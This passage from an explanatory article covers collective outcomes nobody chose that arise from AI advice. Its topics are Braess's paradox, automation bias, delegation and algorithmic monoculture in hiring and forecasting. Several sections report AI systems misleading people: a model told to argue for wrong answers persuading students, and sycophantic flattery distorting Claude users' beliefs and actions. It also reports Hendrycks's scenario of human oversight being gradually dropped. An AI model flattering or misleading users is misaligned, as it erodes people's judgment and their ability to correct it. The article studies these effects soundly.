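# Unintended collective outcomes from AI influence on economic and political choices

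## What an outcome nobody chose is, and how AI enters the decisions behind it

An unchosen collective outcome is a result for a whole market, electorate or society that follows from many separate decisions but that no person or body decided on. Drivers who each decide to drive to work can cause a traffic jam, and depositors who each decide to withdraw some savings can cause a bank to fail, though nobody decided on either result. Such outcomes need not be bad. The price of bread in a competitive market is another example, and it is usually reasonable.

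Economists and sociologists have long studied collective outcomes that nobody chose. AI matters to the subject because people, firms and governments have begun to let it make the separate decisions that lead to them, such as which treatment to ask for, what rent to charge and whose application to look at first. Each decision can be sensible for whoever delegates it, but the combined result may not be.

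### Accidents, misuse, plans and structure

In an AI accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits somebody. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm, for example by faking a politician's voice before a vote. A powerful actor can also choose a collective outcome and impose it on a whole society. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, mention the use of facial recognition in China to watch the Uighur minority.

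Concentrated economic power is harder to classify as chosen or unchosen. According to Whittlestone and Clarke, the technology companies with the largest market share also have the most data, computing power and research talent, which let them build the best products and gain more share. A few firms could come to dominate an economy this way even though each customer only chose the better product. A deliberate scheme could also produce the same result, so one has to know the history to tell which happened.

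The idea that individual motives are a poor guide to collective patterns is much older than AI. The economist Thomas Schelling gave it its best-known form in the 1970s, above all in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Schelling laid out two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when a coin needed only about a third of its neighbours to match it, the coins ended up in large single-kind blocks. Applied to housing, this means a city can become sharply segregated even though every household in it would have been content with a mixed street.

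*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) brought this way of thinking to AI policy. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, and they proposed asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user removes much of the danger of misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident. But a structural risk comes from incentives and surroundings that everyone faces, so the danger stays about the same whichever individual changes course. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing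 mobilisation. On one much-debated reading of the war's origins, the railways helped to cause it even though they ran as their designers intended.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) has since used the same test to define structural harm. Under this definition, a harm is structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. (Alignment means getting a system to act as the people responsible for it intend.) The paper leaves structural risks out of its safety plan because they often call for new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to supply.

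Most disasters mix some bad intent, some incompetence and some bad incentives, so real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The accident therefore had a structural cause. Distinguishing between the categories is still useful in practice, because testing a system before release can reveal malfunctions but not, as Whittlestone and Clarke point out, the wider harm that the system may do while working as intended.

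### Braess's paradox

Road traffic provides a clear example of how good individual decisions can produce a bad collective outcome. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published it in German in 1968, and *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English translation. The numbers below follow a version that *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) popularized.

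Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, some through town A and some through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in reverse order, first the wide one and then the narrow one. Traffic settles at 2,000 cars on each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If 2,100 drivers went through A, their trip would take 66 minutes, compared with 64 through B, and some of them would switch.

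Now the city opens a free road from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to go from Start to A, across to B and on to End arrives in just over 40 minutes. Suppose the 2,000 drivers who already pass through A all follow. They need 20 minutes to reach A and 40 to get from B to End, because all 4,000 cars now share that last narrow road. Their total of 60 minutes is still better than the earlier 65. The drivers who still go straight to B now need 85 minutes, so they switch as well.

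| Who uses the shortcut | Minutes by the shortcut | Minutes through A only | Minutes through B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| The 2,000 who went through A | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| All 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 85 |

Every driver now needs 80 minutes, and any driver who went back to an old route would need 85. Nobody has made a mistake, because the shortcut is the fastest choice whatever the other drivers do. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car on it, while a wide one always takes 45. A navigation app that recommended the shortcut would always show each user the fastest route, but its users would together lose 1,000 hours each morning.

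Braess's own later note, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, calls this counterintuitive but not a real paradox. It happens because an equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by changing route alone, can differ from an optimum, in which the drivers as a group do as well as they can. With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the same shortcut would save everybody time. In the original paper, which uses different roads, the extra link helps when traffic is light, lengthens every trip from 83 to 92 when traffic is moderate, and goes unused when traffic is heavy. So whether following advice helps or hurts the group depends on how many others follow it as well as on how good the advice is.

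*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes the effect as neither rare nor anomalous under realistic assumptions, and lists New York, Boston and Seoul among the places where it has appeared. The evidence from cities is less conclusive than the arithmetic. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, but closing a road also leads some people to give up the trip, which would speed up traffic even without the effect.

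Laboratory evidence is tidier, and some of it involves AI. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose routes for 40 rounds. Each player's cost at equilibrium is 300 without the extra road and 360 with it. In an earlier experiment with people, an average of 14.82 out of 18 took the new route. Among the AI players, the average ranged from 4.74 to 17.71, depending on how the prompt described past rounds. It was lowest when each player received a full transcript of everyone's choices and payoffs, and highest when each received a short summary of its own choices and how much better it could have done. The prompt that best helped each player find its own best route therefore also brought the group closest to the higher-cost equilibrium. Because the result depends so heavily on the wording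 of the prompt, it doesn't predict how today's agents would choose routes, but it does show the paradox occurring among AI decision-makers.

The drivers in the example all want a short trip, and each has an adviser who faithfully serves that wish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that capable, aligned AI agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous results together. Making each system more faithful to its own user does not fix the problem.

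### What people hand over, and to what

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Given a question, it calculates which pieces could plausibly follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers usually train it further to favour answers that people rate as helpful or that pass automated checks. ChatGPT and Claude are products of this kind.

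An AI agent carries out a sequence of actions on someone's behalf. Many agents are language models run in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search or an order to buy, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next instruction. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less its user specifies how to reach the goal, the more it affects the world without a person in between, the more it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the person names the topic and receives the review, without having decided which papers were relevant.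 Such systems were mostly prototypes in 2023 but are now ordinary commercial products.

Even the developers of these systems often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer. Training makes a vast number of small automatic adjustments to the numbers inside the model, favouring whatever improves its score, and no programmer writes the rules that turn a question into a reply. Whittlestone and Clarke call this trial and error, in which developers search for a model that does well on some objective without necessarily knowing how it produces its behaviour. Someone could inspect every one of those numbers and still not find out why a model advised a customer to sell, because the advice depends on a great many of them at once. If asked, the model will generate an explanation by the same process, but that explanation may not match the calculation behind the advice.

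Only some uses of AI systems count as delegation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) limits the term to cases in which an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing enters a consequential decision and the person does little to verify it, compares few alternatives, or thinks less about the matter as a result. Someone with retirement savings who asks a chatbot to explain index funds is looking something up, but accepting its suggested split between shares and bonds without a second opinion is delegation. So is giving an agent access to the account and telling it to rebalance every month, in which case the person may not see the decisions as they happen. Because the definition includes framing, a saver who lets a chatbot pick three options has delegated something even if they choose carefully among them.

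It remains unclear how common delegation in this sense is. Most of the studies that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter. Wide use of chatbots is therefore weaker evidence of such delegation than it appears.

### What AI changes

Braess's drivers reached a bad outcome without computers, but AI can influence decisions faster, on a larger scale and less visibly. Drivers who rely on word of mouth might take months to discover a shortcut, whereas a navigation service can send all 4,000 of them down it on the first morning. AI also comes from a small number of suppliers, so one model can advise millions of people who would otherwise have asked different friends, doctors or brokers. A traffic engineer can diagnose Braess's network from a map, but the reasons behind AI advice lie inside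 a model, and the conversations in which people receive it are mostly private. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare this with the printing press, which changed what people thought over generations and left a partly visible record. None of these features is new in itself, and the two do not claim that AI is uniquely dangerous among information technologies.

The same features can also improve collective results. Braess and colleagues noted that central control of traffic can benefit even drivers who expect to find better routes for themselves. In the example, a service that guided all 4,000 cars could send half through each town, keep everyone off the shortcut and bring the trip back down to 65 minutes. Even if it guided only 2,000 cars and split those evenly, its customers would need 75 minutes instead of 80. However, the drivers who ignored it would need only 60, so every customer would have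 a reason to leave, and a rival could win them over with advice that was better for each of them. Whether an AI adviser eases or worsens a collective problem therefore depends partly on whether it serves its users one at a time or as a group, and on whether they will accept being served as a group.

AI advice also has plainer benefits. It can reach people who cannot afford a professional, improve poor decisions, and bring up options that a person would not have considered. Whittlestone and Clarke add that it could help groups find cooperative strategies and bargain across languages. Its effects should always be compared with the decisions people would have made otherwise, which were often not very good.

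### Four mechanisms

Separate decisions can produce an outcome nobody chose when they are correlated. If a thousand lenders each judge applicants in their own way, their mistakes partly cancel, and someone whom one lender wrongly refuses can get a loan from another. But if they all rely on the same model or very similar ones, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, every lender refuses that applicant.

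Decisions can interact without such similarity. When they do, each decision changes the conditions for the others, as on Braess's roads or when two sellers' pricing agents respond to each other's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues on these grounds that a system whose components are all compliant can still behave unsafely as a whole.

Feedback occurs over time as a system's outputs change what people do and the system, or its successor, learns from data on their changed behaviour. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that filtering AI-written text out of the training data would not break this cycle, because the people who write the remaining text have been taking AI advice.

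Displacement can leave fewer people to notice when any of this goes wrong. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which firms at first check their AI systems' work carefully. After months without a correction, the checks begin to look like a waste of money, and competitors that drop them pull ahead. No firm in the story decides that people should stop running the economy. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis takes this process further, with people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step rather than through a sudden takeover.

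## How advice becomes a decision that no person has examined

Reliance on AI usually starts small. Suppose a firm's manager asks a chatbot to summarise supplier contracts before the lawyer reads them. The first summaries agree with the lawyer's, so the manager starts passing on only the contracts the chatbot flags. The rest go unread, although nobody decided that they should. A year later the firm signs more contracts than its lawyer could read, the junior who used to read them has left, and the firm sets every deadline on the assumption that a review takes minutes. To have people read every contract again, it would need to hire someone and work more slowly.

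The firm began by consulting the AI, got good early results, and checked its advice less. It then lost the skill and time to check, and following the advice became a default that is hard to leave. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, in short experiments or records of single conversations, so the full sequence is still a hypothesis. The evidence is strongest for the middle of the sequence, where people stop checking.

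### Use and delegation

Consultation is already very common. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to a figure in Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), *Who's in Charge?* Most ChatGPT messages ask for information or practical guidance and 30% relate to paid work, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

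Such figures do not distinguish using AI from delegating decisions to it. Someone who has consulted a chatbot about a medicine may have looked up a side effect or may have stopped taking the pills on its advice, and the same goes for legal, financial and personal questions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite surveys suggesting that younger people are more willing to take guidance from AI on important matters.

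A trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring delegation. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But they may have checked the advice elsewhere first. Sharma and colleagues add that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

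Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. Researchers described it in aviation and later in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Omissions are probably harder to catch because there is no recommendation to question.

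*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, but even long experience gave limited protection against wrong ones.

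People can also distrust machines too much. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake use it less afterwards, sometimes less than they should. Other experiments found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Whether people have seen the algorithm make errors may help explain the difference.

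Jones and colleagues tested this directly by having students answer 30 questions about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the last question discussed was always one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

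When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them to abandon a correct answer, compared with 21% for an assistant that had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the assistant that had been right persuaded 38% and the one that had been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Trust also started high, fell when students saw mistakes, and otherwise barely changed. An AI system may therefore win people's trust without good early results, as long as they don't see bad ones. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice comes late, and that many things besides the advice affect the outcome. Aversion can do little to protect people here, because they rarely see the errors that would trigger it.

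### Experiments with wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting one on others.

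In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access scored 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong, and these scores include questions on which they didn't consult it. The difference between the two scores is large by convention, with a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the distance between two proportions) of 0.81, just above the usual threshold of 0.8. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

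The 80% figure describes people who chose to ask, and they may have been the most trusting or the least sure of themselves. The figure also depends on circumstances. In the third experiment, people who earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether they were right rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still accepted more than half of it.

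People can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because the model they used almost always got these wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access to it. In the conditions without payment, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

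Paying people ten cents for each correct answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped only a little. In the fourth experiment, this raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI, far below the 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI. The results were similar when advice appeared automatically, as it now does in many search engines. Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that the model would fail, so their results show how people behave when AI is wrong and nothing warns them, but do not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary life.

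### Disempowerment patterns in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, whereas experiments use artificial questions with known answers. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them to rank economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for them that does not express what they think.

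The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Distortion of actions is the kind closest to delegation. In a mild case, a user asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision. In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, and in a severe case, the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

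One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, which let the researchers study patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. The most common route was flattery, with the assistant confirming what the user already believed. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

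Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Where the potential concerned actions, users typically asked for a complete script, accepted it with a word like "perfect" and came back for the next one.

Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having taken an action that did not fit their values in 0.018%, such as sending a partner an AI-drafted message and regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may not tell the chatbot.

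The researchers studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole trend. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more open about their troubles, or different users may have begun to leave ratings.

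Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to regret something they had done, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed it was false. Developers who train models on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour by accident. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged it.

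The study includes only conversations, so it cannot show whether a user who promised to send a message did so, or asked a friend first. It also covers only Claude, and people who choose other assistants may use them differently.

### When explanations help

A user who cannot judge an answer might still be able to judge the reasons for it, as when a physician compares a model's reasons for suspecting a disease with the patient's condition. The results so far are less encouraging. In a preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more detailed interface made people more trusting of an AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The advice was right three times out of four. People followed correct advice on 67.8% of trials with the sparse interface and 77.4% with the detailed one. They rejected wrong advice on 43.8% of trials with the sparse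 interface and 35.4% with the detailed one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

Arguments can even make a wrong answer more convincing. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer, while others could discuss it with the assistant. On the final question, where the stated answer was always wrong, 17% of the students who saw only the line accepted it, compared with 42% of those who could discuss it.

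Explanations seem to help people who know enough to test them. Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from two earlier experiments, which covered questions students had felt very sure about. The assistant persuaded these students 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On questions students had felt unsure about, the truth had no such advantage. Visibly poor reasoning can also put people off. *Tailored to you* reports that people adopted moral advice less often when it was badly justified.

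People also defer more when an answer is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A manager can check an explanation that points to one clause on page 12 of a contract in a minute, but a fluent paragraph about the supplier's likely intentions contains nothing to check and may only make the advice sound better.

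### Losing the skill to check

People can hand a task to a tool without losing their understanding of it. In what psychologists call cognitive offloading, a person gives a tool a well-defined part of a problem and keeps control of the rest, as when a student works out what to calculate and then uses a calculator for the sum. Shaw and Nave contrast this with cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why students who used generative AI for mathematics retained less knowledge, when calculators and spreadsheets had brought no such decline.

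Firms can lose understanding in the same way. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that software teams that accept AI-written code without studying it build up a "cognitive debt", a growing gap between what their program does and what they understand about it. Some teams do this deliberately to deliver faster. The debt is hard to notice because using AI makes people more confident.

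Not every skill is worth keeping, and Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars when they have GPS. Professionals also do not always defer to AI. In a randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, since a statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians who worked without it. However, this comparison did not test whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

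### Why a firm may delegate despite seeing the risk

A manager who understands all this may still stop checking. Suppose two firms compete for work worth 100, and checking the AI's output costs a firm 5. If both firms check, or neither does, they split the work evenly. If only one checks, the other is faster and takes 70 of the 100. A firm that skips the checks can expect to lose 15 to undetected errors.

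| Firm's expected profit | Rival checks | Rival skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | 45 | 25 |
| Firm skips checks | 55 | 35 |

A firm earns 10 more by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both firms skip and earn 35 instead of 45. Like the drivers on Braess's shortcut, neither firm gains by switching back alone. An official with a backlog may face a milder version of this problem if colleagues who approve the system's suggestions clear more cases.

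Skipping the check brings in 20 more in work and saves 5 in costs, so checking would become the better choice if a firm expected errors to cost it more than 25. Legal liability could raise the cost that far, and so could customers who notice mistakes and leave. The firm does not count harm to outsiders unless someone makes it pay for that harm. A firm that rarely learns of its errors will also underestimate their cost, which adds to the competitive pressure to skip the check.

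Competition between people who delegate can also turn out well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on delegation that draws on evolutionary game theory, the study of how more successful strategies spread through a population. In one game, a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members delegated to a ready-made agent or programmed their own, perhaps because this committed them in advance and kept them from reacting emotionally to one another. In a model where people could delegate or play for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run.

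The same research found that gains in the experiments were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves. In another model, people became less cooperative once they could count on artificial agents to cooperate. Other experiments found that delegation increases dishonesty, and that people preferred agents whose design implied cheating because this let the cheating stay covert.

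These results rest on strong assumptions. According to Han and colleagues, models of mixed human and AI populations often give the artificial agents simple fixed rules and typically treat them as independent of one another, whereas real agents may belong to the same company. The models also assume that strategies spread according to how well they actually work. A firm that never learns which contracts its chatbot misread cannot tell whether delegation has helped, and its rivals may copy it because delegation looks fast and cheap.

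## Many decisions made by a few similar models

Firms that copy one another's use of AI may also make the same mistakes, because they buy the same model or a very similar one. This is called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing only one crop, which can let a single disease ruin a whole region. Shared mistakes also matter when there is no crisis, because they don't cancel out.

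### Why independent mistakes cancel

Suppose 1,000 bakeries each forecast tomorrow's demand, and a typical forecast is off by 100 loaves. If their mistakes are unrelated, some bake too many and others too few, and the total is about right. If they all buy the same forecast and it is 100 loaves too high for each bakery, they throw away 100,000 loaves between them.

Let s² be the variance of one forecast's error, which measures how widely such errors scatter, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two bakeries. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of N errors contains s² once for each bakery and r s² once for each of the N(N - 1) ordered pairs of bakeries. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

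(1 - r)s²/N + r s²

The term with N in it shrinks as more bakeries join, while the other term, r s², stays the same. Dividing s² by the whole expression gives the effective number of independent deciders, N/(1 + (N - 1)r), which is how many unrelated bakeries would produce an equally accurate average. As N grows, this number approaches 1/r.

The table measures errors in hundreds of loaves, so that s² = 1, and takes N = 1,000.

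| Correlation r | Variance of the average | Typical error per bakery | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 3 loaves | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 32 loaves | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 71 loaves | 2 |
| 0.77 | 0.77 | 88 loaves | 1.3 |

If the forecasts' errors are even modestly correlated, averaging a thousand of them is only as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. The formula also leaves out constant bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. If every forecast is always 20 loaves too high, the average will be 20 loaves too high as well.

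### How similar the models' mistakes are

The 0.77 in the table was measured in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It is the average correlation between two models' errors. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions. Some of the correlation between the models would also appear among unrelated forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

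In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured far more models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions with more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

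Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Switching suppliers may therefore add less diversity as models improve.

Unrelated models can share mistakes more often than random guessing would predict, because a trick question can mislead them in the same way, as it can two people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question and comparing a pair's agreement with that level. The correction helps in choosing which two models to combine. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to a society in which everybody uses one or another of these models, because a question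 that misleads all of them is part of the problem.

Tests published in 2026 also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions, and often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The sample is small, and some of the overlap could be chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would be right on more than 99% of questions. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first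 one's answer is therefore less informative than it may seem.

### Questions without a right answer

Much of the advice people ask for has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models respond 50 times each to 100 requests that allow many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They used software to score how similar two responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical responses. A single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. For comparison, responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

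Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy to beat. Two responses to the same request share a topic and usually a length and style, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared only responses with different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of the original tests. The convergence therefore looks real but much smaller than it first appeared.

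Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, compared with 90.2% in the original study's data. But people have used this comparison since antiquity, and neither study shows how often people today would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" responses.

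Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' creative answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review controlled studies in which AI improved individual stories or ideas but made them more alike across people. These studies are more relevant to collective outcomes because they show the similarity passing from the models to their users.

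### Rejected by every employer

An applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so it matters whether employers make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model, it is 10%. Among a million suitable applicants, 100,000 would then get no offers, whereas with independent mistakes almost certainly everyone would get at least one. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would notice no difference.

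Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this systemic failure. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, a shared model scores a billion.

Employers' hiring decisions were never independent, since recruiters share prejudices and often want the same things, but employers do differ. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who faced prejudice at one firm might escape it at the next. A shared screening tool can remove that chance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was turned down by one employer after another. He eventually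 learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Such cases show that the problem can happen, but not how common it is. By 2021, about 700 companies used one vendor, HireVue, but they may have set up its tools differently. Kim and colleagues note that little research has been done on what happens when several firms share an algorithm, even though New York City requires employers to audit their hiring tools.

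Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments. Bommasani and colleagues trained models on credit and census records, some on the same people's data and others on separate samples. Models trained on the same data usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although overall error rates were nearly identical. The overlap was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so a check for racial bias could miss it. Building on a shared pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests with photographs, it produced less overlap than training each model from scratch, perhaps because the pretrained model had learned from a much wider range of images.

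Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with real résumés and job descriptions, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all of them had used a single model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been wrong for the job, but the gap between 0.3% and 20% shows that decisions made by different models can be far from independent.

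### A better algorithm and worse hires

A shared algorithm can also hurt the firms that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

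Imagine three candidates, one of them excellent and the others of little use. In the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for a recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the excellent candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm then has these chances of hiring that person:

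| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
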